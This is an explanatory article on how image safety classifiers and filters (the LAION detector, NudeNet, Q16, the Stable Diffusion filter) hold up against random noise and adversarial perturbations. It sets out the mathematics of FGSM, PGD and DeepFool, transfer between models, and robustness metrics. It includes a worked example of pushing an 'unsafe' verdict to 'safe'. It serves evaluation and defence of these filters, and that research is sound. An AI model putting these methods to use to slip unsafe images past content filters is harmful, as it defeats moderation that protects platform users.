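# Robustness of image safety classifiers to random and adversarial perturbations

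## What image safety classifiers are and what can be done to their input

An image safety classifier is a machine-learning model that labels an image "safe" or "unsafe", sometimes with a category such as nudity, violence or hate. Perturbations are changes to an image that don't change what it shows, and a classifier is robust if its label stays correct despite them. They can be accidental, as when a camera sensor adds noise or a website compresses the file, or deliberate, as when someone alters a forbidden picture to get it past a filter. Some perturbations are too faint for a person to notice but still change the label from "unsafe" to "safe".

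### Where the classifiers sit and what their mistakes cost

Online platforms run image safety classifiers on uploads, usually together with human moderators. Platforms don't have to build their own classifiers, because OpenAI, Amazon and Google offer image moderation as a service. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) audited all three services.

Groups that collect training data for other AI models use the classifiers too. In 2022 LAION, a non-profit research organisation, published a dataset of 5.8 billion captioned web images. Each entry includes an estimated probability that the image is "NSFW" (not safe for work, which here mostly means sexual), according to the accompanying paper, *LAION-5B* (2022). NVIDIA offers the same detector to anyone for filtering datasets, according to its software documentation, *NSFW Classifier*.

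The other main use of safety classifiers is in image generators. Stable Diffusion, an open generator released in 2022, passes each finished picture through a filter and shows the user a black image if the filter flags it. Researchers also use safety classifiers to measure how safe image generators are. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of these classifiers, lists many studies that rely on one or two of them for this purpose, so a classifier's errors can also affect published safety results.

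The harm from a missed unsafe image depends on whether it is on a platform, where people see and share it, or in a training set, where later models learn from it. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, report that LAION withdrew LAION-5B after thousands of instances of suspected child sexual abuse material were discovered in it. LAION had removed some unsafe images and only tagged others, so we can't tell from this how many its detector missed. LAION has since released Re-LAION-5B, a version with additional safety fixes.

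Wrongly blocking a safe image does less noticeable harm, and it affects some groups more than others. Leu and colleagues ran three NSFW classifiers on ordinary photographs of people. On one collection, LAION's detector flagged 18.5% of the pictures of women and 0.7% of the pictures of men. Many of the women were just eating, playing sports or posing for a camera. A dataset builder who relies on these classifications ends up with fewer women in the data, and an artist whose work is blocked loses visibility and income. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden or "a man".

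### From pixels to a verdict

To a computer, an image is an array of numbers. Each pixel has three, one each for red, green and blue. In an ordinary file, these are whole numbers from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the maximum). Researchers usually divide them by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. Many classifiers shrink the image before classifying it. Leu and colleagues fed two of their classifiers images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers per image.

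An encoder then turns this array into a much shorter list of numbers that describes what the image shows. The most common encoder in this field is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions so that an image and its caption receive similar lists. One widely used version produces 768 numbers per image.

A small decision layer turns the list into a score. In the LAION detector, according to NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.models.nsfw*, it converts 768 numbers to 64, then 512, then 256, then one, which a final function maps to the range from 0 to 1. These steps use about 214,000 adjustable weights. The encoder has hundreds of millions, so nearly all the processing of an altered pixel happens in a model that was not built for safety work.

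The last step is a comparison. If $C(I)$ is the score of image $I$ and $t$ is the threshold, the verdict is

$$y(I) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (unsafe)} & \text{if } C(I) > t \\ 0 \text{ (safe)} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Leu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 for the LAION detector. At that threshold, images that score 0.74 and 0.98 are both classified as unsafe, but their margins (the distance from score to threshold) are 0.04 and 0.28. A perturbation that lowers each score by 0.05 changes only the first image's classification. A lower threshold catches more unsafe images but also blocks more safe ones. NVIDIA advises users to look through a sample of scores and set the threshold for their own purpose.

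### Five open classifiers

Much of the evidence on robustness comes from five classifiers that anyone can download. All are conventional classifiers, meaning they have an encoder and a small decision layer but no language model.

| Classifier | Encoder | Training method | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | Xception | Whole network trained on labelled images | About 160,000 automatically labelled real images, by Qu and colleagues' account |
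| Q16 | CLIP | Two learned prompts, encoder unchanged | 1,506 photographs from a database of 2,941 |
| MultiHeaded | CLIP | Five small heads, encoder unchanged | 800 generated images, 60% of them for training |
| LAION NSFW detector | CLIP | Small network, encoder unchanged | About 242,000 samples, not all hand-labelled |
| Stable Diffusion filter | CLIP | None: measures closeness to fixed concepts | None: 17 sexual concepts and 3 "special care" concepts |

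Several of these entries need a comment, because the sources don't always agree.

NudeNet is the only one of the five classifiers that does not use CLIP. Its encoder is Xception, an older type of image-recognition network, and its developer trained the whole classifier solely to recognise nudity. Qu and colleagues report that the classifier was trained on 160,000 images, but notAI-tech's *NudeNet*, the developer's own description, gives that figure for a companion tool that locates body parts and points to a separate dataset for the classifier. The size of the classifier's training set is therefore less certain than the usual citation suggests. According to notAI-tech, the current package is built around the body-part detector, so results for the classifier concern an older tool.

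Q16 takes its name from question 16 of a standard questionnaire about datasets, which asks whether the data might offend, threaten or cause anxiety. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, started from the fact that CLIP can encode sentences as well as pictures. They wrote one sentence for "positive" images and one for "negative" images, encoded both, and then adjusted the two resulting lists of numbers until they separated the training photographs as well as possible. To classify a new image $x$, Q16 computes its cosine similarity to each learned prompt $z$,

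$$\mathrm{Sim}(x,z) = \frac{E(x)\cdot z}{\lVert E(x)\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert},$$

where $E(x)$ is the encoder's output, and picks the closer prompt. Accounts of Q16 often give its training set as 2,941 images, but that is the size of the whole database. Schramowski and colleagues used only the 962 photographs that people had rated as clearly immoral and the 712 rated as clearly moral, and trained on 1,506 of those at a time. Accuracy on the rest reached 96.3%. The test left out every photograph with a middling rating, so it was an easier exam than real moderation.

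MultiHeaded has a separate head for each of five categories: sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political. *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023) introduced it and labelled 800 generated images, of which 580 were safe. Training used 60% of the set, so MultiHeaded learned all five categories from around 130 unsafe images. It is the only one of the five classifiers trained on generated images.

The LAION detector's training data is less clearly documented. *LAION-5B* describes 682,000 training images, gathered largely by searching an earlier dataset with keywords, but says they were used for a previous version of the detector with a different encoder. Leu and colleagues give about 242,000 samples for the CLIP version. LAION's *CLIP based NSFW Detector* (2022) warns that people did not check all the training labels by hand. They did check the labels of a 3,000-image test set, and *Into the LAIONs Den*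 (2023) notes that LAION reported an accuracy of 96.1% on it.

The Stable Diffusion filter compares an image's CLIP encoding with 17 stored encodings of words and blocks the image if its similarity to any of them exceeds that word's threshold. It needed no training of its own. If the image is close to any of three further "special care" concepts, all depictions of children, the filter lowers the 17 thresholds. Qu and colleagues count both groups together, as 20 concepts. The developers published the encodings without the words, but Rando and colleagues recovered the words and found that all 17 concern sex or nudity, so the filter doesn't block images for violence.

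Such narrow coverage is typical. NudeNet and the LAION detector also look mainly for sexual content. Q16 covers violence, self-harm and much else, though Qu and colleagues judge from its training data that it does not cover sexual content. Researchers often run Q16 and NudeNet together and treat an image as unsafe if either flags it. The pair covers more kinds of unsafe content, but an image that only one of them flags will pass if that classifier's verdict changes.

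### Classifiers that answer in words

A newer design uses a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written instruction and replies in text. A user can ask whether an image is safe and define "unsafe" in the question. Qu and colleagues built three such classifiers, from the open models LLaVA and InstructBLIP and from OpenAI's GPT-4V. The replies were sometimes long or evasive, so a second, smaller language model sorted them into "safe", "unsafe" and "uncertain", counting refusals as "unsafe". These classifiers cover many more kinds of content than conventional ones, since the user can describe a new category in a sentence, but they are slower and more expensive. In 2024 GPT-4V needed about 50 minutes and $20 for a thousand images, which is too slow and expensive for a dataset of billions. Like the older design, LLaVA relies on CLIP to encode the image.

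### Three kinds of perturbation

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and correctly labels a picture of a cat.

A random perturbation is a change made by chance, without any knowledge of the classifier. The usual choice is Gaussian noise, which raises or lowers each of the 150,528 numbers by its own random amount, mostly close to zero. The cat picture then looks slightly grainy or no different at all.

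An optimised perturbation can be just as faint, but someone has computed it to change the verdict. The cat picture looks the same and the classifier now labels it "dog". The textbook definition treats this as a search for the change $\Delta x$ that solves

$$\max_{\Delta x}\; L(\theta,\, x + \Delta x,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \Delta x \rVert \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the classifier's weights. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. The condition on the right keeps the change small. The search normally uses the gradient, which gives for every pixel value at once whether a small increase or decrease would raise the loss, and how steeply. The standard algorithms differ in the number and size of their steps. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial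 example.

A visible transformation changes a picture noticeably, but people can still recognise what it shows. The cat picture looks strange with its colours inverted, for instance, but it is still clearly a cat. Other examples are blur, a painted style and a grid of smaller pictures. Making such changes requires no mathematics or knowledge of the classifier, and some occur without any intent to deceive. For example, Qu and colleagues found many painted-looking and grid-shaped pictures among the generated images that classifiers got wrong.

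### How researchers measure the size of a change

To compare perturbations fairly, researchers hold their size fixed, and for that they need a measure of size. The usual one is the maximum-change norm, written $L_\infty$:

$$\lVert \Delta x \rVert_\infty = \max_i |\Delta x_i| .$$

The L∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest absolute change to any single number in the array. If three values change by 0.004, −0.010 and 0.007, the norm is 0.010. The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum allowed value of this norm.

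Qu and colleagues set ε = 0.01. In an ordinary image file, where each colour value runs from 0 to 255, this allows a change of up to 2.55. These files store only whole numbers, so each value in a saved picture can change by at most 2. Few people would notice the difference on a smooth patch of sky.

The budget limits how far each number can move, but not how many can move. A perturbation with ε = 0.01 may alter all 150,528 of them. Turning one pixel from black to white has a norm of 1, a hundred times the budget, even though a viewer might take the pixel for a speck of dust. Inverting the colours also far exceeds the budget, because it turns black into white. The norm therefore works well for faint changes spread over a whole picture, but is nearly useless for visible transformations. A better test for those is whether people still recognise what the picture shows.

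### What the attacker knows, and the word "targeted"

Computing a gradient requires access to the classifier's weights, which is called white-box access. Anyone who downloads one of the five open classifiers has it. Under black-box access, a person can only submit images and see the output, which may be a score or only a verdict. Commercial services normally work this way, and the audit in *Old Tricks, New Models* was a black-box one. Qu and colleagues left GPT-4V out of their robustness tests because its gradients weren't available to them, so their results don't show whether it is robust. A white-box test shows what any user could do to an open classifier, but for a closed service it shows a worst case that would first require access to the weights.

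The word "targeted" often causes confusion because it has a narrower meaning in research papers than in everyday speech. In everyday speech, it could describe any perturbation aimed at a particular classifier, which is what "optimised" means here. In research papers, a targeted attack pushes the image towards one chosen class, while an untargeted attack pushes it away from the correct class and succeeds with any wrong class. With a hundred classes, getting a classifier to label a cat as a teapot is harder than getting it to label the cat as anything but a cat.

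When a classifier can only return "safe" or "unsafe", untargeted and targeted attacks have the same goal. If the classifier gives the correct label probability $p$, it gives the other label $1 - p$. The untargeted attack tries to maximize $-\log p$, and the targeted attack tries to minimize $-\log(1-p)$. Both do this by lowering $p$, so a gradient step changes each pixel in the same direction under either attack.

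Vision-language classifiers are an exception, because they can reply with any text. An attack that only pushes such a model away from "the image is safe" may make it describe objects in the image instead of calling the image unsafe. Qu and colleagues therefore targeted the opposite verdict in their attacks on LLaVA and InstructBLIP, and counted an attack as successful only when the reply amounted to that verdict.

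## Why random noise does little and optimised noise does much

A random perturbation and an optimised one can change every pixel value by the same amount and still affect a classifier very differently. A linear score is the simplest model in which this happens. It multiplies each of the $n$ numbers in an image by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant:

$$s(x) = w\cdot x + b = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i + b .$$

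A score above 0 means "unsafe" and a score below 0 means "safe". If a perturbation adds $\eta_i$ to the $i$-th number, the score changes by $w\cdot\eta$, whatever the picture shows. Whether a perturbation can change the label depends on how large this sum can become when no single change exceeds the budget ε.

### Random changes cancel and chosen changes add up

Suppose that chance moves each value up or down by exactly ε. Each change is then as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so most of them cancel. The average total is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is

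$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2} = \varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_2 .$$

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of ε has the same effect.

Someone who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change. To lower the score, they reduce every value that has a positive weight and increase every value that has a negative one. Nothing cancels, and the score falls by

$$\varepsilon\textstyle\sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

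No perturbation within the budget can do more, because each value already contributes as much as the budget allows.

The worst case therefore exceeds the typical random case by a factor of $\lVert w\rVert_1/\lVert w\rVert_2$. This factor is largest, at $\sqrt{n}$, when all weights have the same size. It falls to 1 when only one weight is nonzero, and a random change then does as much as a chosen one. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* that for weights drawn at random, the factor approaches about $0.8\sqrt{n}$ as $n$ grows, which is close to the maximum.

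### A worked example

Suppose an image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, and every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. The function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the score $s$ into the probability that the image is unsafe. A score of 1.2 gives a probability of 77%, so the classifier blocks the image.

With ε = 0.01, each value can move the score by 0.00001. If the directions are random, the total behaves like a walk of 150,528 steps, each equally likely to go forward or back. Such a walk typically ends about $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$ steps from its start, so the score moves by about 0.004 and the probability changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

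If every step lowers the score, it falls by 1.5 to about −0.3, which corresponds to a 42% probability, and the verdict flips to "safe". Changes of 0.008 would have been enough to reach the threshold. Random changes would typically move the score that far only if ε were about 3, which is three times the whole range from black to white.

In a saved file, rounding limits each change to 2 steps out of 255, so the score would fall by only 1.18. This image would narrowly stay "unsafe", but an image with a slightly smaller margin would lose that label.

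Real networks show a gap of this kind. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial examples", includes experiments on small networks that read handwritten digits from 784-pixel images. Optimised perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 made a network misread every digit. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, yet the network still read about half of them correctly. The noise was about 16 times as strong but caused fewer errors. The linear argument gives a factor of 28, the square root of 784, which is the right order of magnitude.

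### From a linear score to a deep network

A deep network isn't linear, but its gradient describes how it responds to small changes around a given image:

$$s(x+\eta) \approx s(x) + \nabla s(x)\cdot\eta .$$

The same argument applies with the gradient in place of the weights, as long as the linear approximation is accurate over a distance of ε. In a conventional safety classifier, backpropagation computes this gradient from the score through the decision layer and the encoder to the pixels.

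Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they usually behave almost linearly, whereas earlier speculation had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. They pointed out that designers deliberately build networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. When they moved a digit image steadily along one adversarial direction, the network's raw class scores changed in nearly straight pieces, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) places this "linear theory" first among several competing explanations.

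Mathematicians have since proved versions of the argument for networks with random weights. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks whose layers get narrower and whose units pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. In most such networks, most inputs $x$ have an adversarial perturbation of length at most order $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt{n}$, and following the gradient finds it. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) showed that one step is enough for two-layer networks. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extended the result to deeper networks and explained that it holds because the networks are nearly linear.

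Purely geometric arguments can show that most images lie close to a decision boundary, the surface on which the classifier's verdict changes. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) notes that this explains why adversarial examples are common but not why such simple methods find them. These theorems help because near-linearity explains both. However, a network with random weights has learned nothing, so the theorems show that the weakness can exist before training but not how severe it is in a trained classifier.

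### Where the linear picture fails

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation. The networks it examined divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. If the explanation were literally true, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption.

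That conclusion is too strong if the assumption only has to hold approximately, because a line made of many short pieces can still be almost straight. But there is other evidence that the gradient changes along the way. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) found that successful perturbations followed the original gradient less closely as they grew larger, and some pointed partly against it. The initial gradient is therefore useful for choosing where to start, but doesn't reliably predict the direction of the full perturbation.

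In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the shape of the decision boundary around 100 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes. For each photograph, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, and stayed small throughout. This contradicts a suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples sit in rare, isolated "pockets". The boundary was also more curved along these adversarial directions than along random ones, so tests with random noise can make it look flatter than it is in the directions an attacker would use.

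### The square-root rule and its conditions

The best-known theorem on random and worst-case noise depends on curvature. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already proved that linear classifiers tolerate more random noise than worst-case noise by a factor of order $\sqrt{n}$. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended this result to nonlinear classifiers in *Robustness of classifiers*. They measured perturbations by Euclidean length, $\lVert r\rVert_2$, instead of by the largest single change.

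Let $r^*$ be the shortest perturbation that changes the verdict. Now restrict the attacker to combinations of $m$ randomly chosen directions, and let $r_m$ be the shortest perturbation that still works. Then

$$\lVert r_m\rVert_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}\;\lVert r^*\rVert_2 .$$

With $m = n$ there is no restriction, and the two lengths are equal. With $m = 1$ the attacker can only scale a single random direction up or down, which is pure noise, and the perturbation must be about $\sqrt{n}$ times as long. But an attacker restricted to 1% of the directions needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum length, and if the minimum perturbation is invisible, this longer one may be too.

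The theorem has three conditions:

- The boundary between the two classes is smooth.
- The boundary bends little compared with its distance from the image. If $\kappa$ is its curvature, then $\kappa\lVert r^*\rVert_2$ must stay below about $0.2\,m/n$, divided by a constant that is close to 1 when $m$ is large.
- The random directions are not unusually lucky ones. The result holds with high probability, not for every draw, and its bounds are much looser for a single direction than for several hundred.

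Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four networks, using 1,000 images for each. The average length stayed within 10% of the prediction as they reduced $m$ from $n$ to $n/100$. For photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 400, and noise strong enough to change the label was plainly visible.

This test did not settle the case of pure noise. Fawzi and colleagues estimated a curvature low enough for the theorem to apply at $m = n/1000$, but for a single direction the theorem requires a boundary more than a hundred times flatter. They also estimated the curvature on two-dimensional slices that included a random direction, and Paiton and colleagues later found less curvature in random directions than in adversarial ones.

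Franceschi and colleagues tested pure noise. They used a weaker condition that only requires the boundary near the image to fit between two parallel planes. For perturbations with a limit on the change to each value, their factor is again $\lVert w\rVert_1/\lVert w\rVert_2$, with the gradient at the nearest boundary point in place of $w$. Their estimate of the noise level at which 1.5% of random draws change the label matched the behaviour of VGG-19, a deep network, on 200 ImageNet photographs. They also found that most photographs kept their label when each colour value was reduced to 3 bits, which leaves 8 shades instead of 256.

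The rule gives only a ratio, so it does not guarantee that an image is safe from random noise. If an image is very close to the boundary, even 400 times the shortest distance may be a small amount of noise. In the worked example, noise with ε = 0.01 can change the classification only of images whose scores are within about 0.01 of the threshold, while the optimised perturbation can change it for every image with a margin below 1.5.

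### Larger images

If the number of inputs matters, larger images should be easier to attack. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tested this by shrinking the same photographs to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side and training separate classifiers at each size. The study measured the average squared change per value that was enough to fool a classifier on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. It generally fell as the images grew.

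One of the tested models resembles a conventional safety classifier, with a small trained network on top of an unchanged CLIP encoder. On photographs of vegetable seeds, it was the easiest of the four undefended designs to fool. The average squared change needed to fool it fell from 0.00000174 at 64 pixels to 0.00000017 at 400. The second figure is equivalent to a typical change of about a tenth of one step on the 0–255 scale. Saving the picture would erase most changes that small, so the result is better evidence of the model's sensitivity than of a practical attack.

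The CLIP result also doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory. The encoder receives every image at 224 by 224 pixels, so it read the same number of values in all four cases. Something else, perhaps the finer detail in the larger originals, must have contributed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much of the overall trend comes from geometry and how much from network design. They also found that real image classes occupy tiny volumes in the space of possible images, which violates an assumption behind theorems that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions.

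### Three standard ways to compute a perturbation

The three best-known algorithms all use the linear approximation, but they differ in how far they trust it.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

As before, $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the classifier's weights and $y$ the correct label. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε. FGSM solves the maximisation problem exactly for a linear approximation of the loss. For a linear score, it produces the worst-case perturbation from the worked example. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. This budget is large, but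 the digits remain readable because they are nearly black and white. They also showed a deep network mislabelling a photograph at ε = 0.007.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the permitted range. Like FGSM, PGD is used to maximise the loss within a fixed budget, but its repeated steps can follow a gradient that changes direction. With a single step of size ε from the original image, PGD becomes FGSM. Although its name refers to gradient descent, PGD increases the loss, which is equivalent to descending the negative loss.

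A many-step search could get stuck at a poor solution. To check this, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The searches ended in many different places, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The researchers therefore conjectured that no method relying only on gradients will do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from digits and small photographs, and they acknowledged that there might be rare, stronger perturbations that such a search would miss.

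DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, solves a different problem. It has no fixed budget and looks for the shortest route to the boundary. For a linear score $f$, a formula gives the answer at once:

$$r^* = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w .$$

For a deep network, DeepFool replaces $w$ with the gradient at the current image, moves to where the boundary would be if the network were linear, and repeats until the label changes. A small extra push carries the image across the boundary. In the worked example, the formula gives a change of 1.2 × 0.001 / 0.1505 ≈ 0.008 to each value, the minimum found earlier.

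DeepFool estimates how far an image lies from the boundary. This distance differs from the image's margin, because two images with the same margin can lie at different distances if the score changes more steeply around one of them. The estimate can be too high, because the method takes the step that looks best each time and may not find the shortest route overall.

On GoogLeNet, a network for photographs, DeepFool's perturbations were about 25 times shorter on average than those of FGSM. The comparison favours DeepFool because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured Euclidean length, which FGSM doesn't minimise, and gave FGSM one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. They also found that on some datasets FGSM could not change every label, however large they made ε. This result is more informative, because a large enough step always succeeds with a linear two-class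 score.

### Why a perturbation can carry over to another model

All three algorithms need the gradients of some model, but the perturbation they produce may also work on a different one. Researchers call this transfer. Linear scores again show how it can happen. Suppose two classifiers have weights of the same size, and that the signs of their weights agree on a share $q$ of the inputs. A worst-case perturbation for the first shifts the score of the second by

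$$\varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_1\,(2q-1).$$

If half the signs agree, as they would by chance, the shift is zero. With the numbers from the worked example, 60% agreement gives a shift of 0.3, nearly 80 times the typical effect of random noise. At about 90% agreement, the second classifier's decision flips too. A perturbation can therefore transfer between models that are far from identical.

Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer by training digit networks on separate halves of a dataset. They computed perturbations for one network and tried them on two others.

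| Perturbation | Error: different layers, same half of the data | Error: same layers, other half of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised for the first network, strength about 0.06 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Optimised, enlarged to strength 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Perturbations just large enough to fool the first network rarely fooled the others, especially the one trained on different data. Enlarging them in the same direction made them much more effective, while random noise of the same strength did almost nothing. This fits the linear account, in which a perturbation has less effect on a second network because the two networks agree only partly, and a larger perturbation can make up for the loss.

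Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples transfer between models because the models learn similar weights for the same task. They altered images of digits to fool a deep network, then gave the same images to a simple linear model. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A safe/unsafe classifier has only one possible wrong answer for each image, so two such classifiers that are both wrong about an image always agree.

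Similar weights can't fully explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) cites later work that found dissimilar weights in different ImageNet models. Networks with different weights can still respond to pixels in similar ways, and other researchers attribute transfer to shared features or similar decision boundaries. Another proposal is that each model is vulnerable in many directions, some of which are shared between models. Paiton and colleagues found many directions in which the decision boundary is nearby, which makes such overlap more plausible, but they did not measure transfer.

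Hiding a classifier's weights does not by itself protect it, because a perturbation made against one model can transfer to another. Four of the five open safety classifiers use CLIP, so a perturbation that changes CLIP's representation of an image could affect more than one of them, at least if they use the same version of CLIP. Qu and colleagues tested these classifiers against random and adversarial perturbations, but a perturbation's success against one classifier does not show how well it transfers to another. Transfer can depend on the attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) found that the adversarial examples hardest to resist through adversarial training were also less likely to transfer.

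## How robustness is measured and how the numbers mislead

A perturbation may change how a classifier labels one image but not another, so researchers summarise their results over many images. The three usual measures count different sets of images, and the choice of set can make a weak classifier look strong.

### Three measures and their denominators

Let $S$ be the set of images that a classifier labels correctly before anyone changes them. Write $f(x)$ for its verdict on image $x$, $y$ for the correct label and $a(x)$ for the image after attack $a$. Robust accuracy is

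$$\mathrm{RA}(a)=\frac{\#\{x\in S : f(a(x))=y\}}{\#S}.$$

Qu and colleagues use this definition, and their attack success rate is $1-\mathrm{RA}$. *Old Tricks, New Models* defines the attack success rate differently:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(a)=\frac{\#\{x : f(x)=\text{unsafe and } f(a(x))=\text{safe}\}}{\#\{x : f(x)=\text{unsafe}\}}.$$

This rate measures how stable the verdicts are, not how accurate they are. The formula does not use the correct labels, and its denominator includes every image the service flagged, rightly or wrongly.

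The third measure is the smallest successful perturbation. If $a_\varepsilon$ is the attack at strength ε, then

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\varepsilon : f(a_\varepsilon(x))\neq f(x)\}.$$

Researchers usually report the mean or median perturbation strength at which an image's verdict changes. Images whose verdict never changes have no such value, and *Old Tricks, New Models* leaves them out. For one type of blur, that removed 14% of the flagged images. Dropping the most robust images makes a classifier look weaker than it is. A median can include them if they make up less than half of the total, because they only need to be ranked above the rest.

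None of these measures counts the unsafe images that a classifier missed before the attack. Suppose one classifier catches 90 of 100 unsafe images and still catches 60 of them under attack, for a robust accuracy of 67%. Another catches only 50 but still catches 45 of them under attack, for a robust accuracy of 90%. The second looks far more robust, but it lets through 55 unsafe images under attack, compared with 40 for the first. The share of unsafe images that a classifier catches under attack is its robust accuracy on unsafe images multiplied by the share it caught before the attack. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, OpenAI's service let through 88 of 1,000 pornographic images before any attack, and the attack success rates exclude them.

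Other studies include images that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) divides the number of images classified correctly under attack by the total number of test images. For a network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks, it reports an accuracy of 87.14% without an attack and 44.04% under attack. The second figure would be 50.5% if it covered only the images that the network classified correctly without an attack.

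### Average and worst case

Suppose again that 100 unsafe images reach a classifier, which catches 80 of them. Researchers try three attacks on those 80.

| Attack | Images still caught | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 95% |
| B | 40 | 50% |
| C | 20 | 25% |
| Average | 45.3 | 57% |

The classifier catches an average of 57% of the images if the attacker picks one of the three at random. An attacker who has seen the table will use C, and the classifier will then catch only 20 of the 100 images.

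Even 20 is an upper limit, because the attacker can choose a different attack for each image. If B works on 5 of the 20 images that survive C, only 15 remain. The totals in the table are compatible with any number from 0 to 20. The figure that matters against a set of attacks $A$ is therefore

$$\mathrm{RA}_{\text{worst}}=\frac{\#\{x\in S : f(a(x))=y \text{ for every } a\in A\}}{\#S}\;\le\;\min_{a\in A}\mathrm{RA}(a).$$

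*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends reporting accuracy against the best attack for each image. This accuracy is usually slightly lower than accuracy against the best single attack, and much lower than the average across attacks. For one network that Croce and Hein tested, accuracy was 20.44% against the best single attack and 18.50% against the best attack for each image.

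Qu and colleagues report robust accuracy for each of four perturbations (Gaussian noise, FGSM, PGD and DeepFool) and the average across them. On real-world images, the LAION detector averages 51%, although its robust accuracy under PGD is 0.1%. Gaussian noise changes almost none of its classifications and so contributes 25 of the 51 percentage points.

An average is a good summary when nobody is choosing the perturbation. If a platform knows how often its uploads arrive compressed, resized or noisy, it can weight the results by those frequencies and predict the classifier's accuracy. Worst-case tests can still help with rare but serious accidents. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the fault, while a deliberate search might find it.

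### Two directions of error

A perturbation can make a classifier pass an unsafe image or flag a safe one, and robust accuracy often combines the two errors. Suppose a test uses 500 correctly classified images, 300 safe and 200 unsafe, and an attack changes the verdict on 150 of the unsafe ones and none of the safe ones. Robust accuracy is 70%, but the classifier now catches only 50 of the 200 unsafe images.

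Qu and colleagues drew samples of 500 correctly classified images and did not report changes from "safe" to "unsafe" separately from changes in the other direction, so their figures don't show how often an attack gets an unsafe image through. *Old Tricks, New Models* counts only changes from "unsafe" to "safe", which matter more for moderation because they are what someone uploading forbidden material wants.

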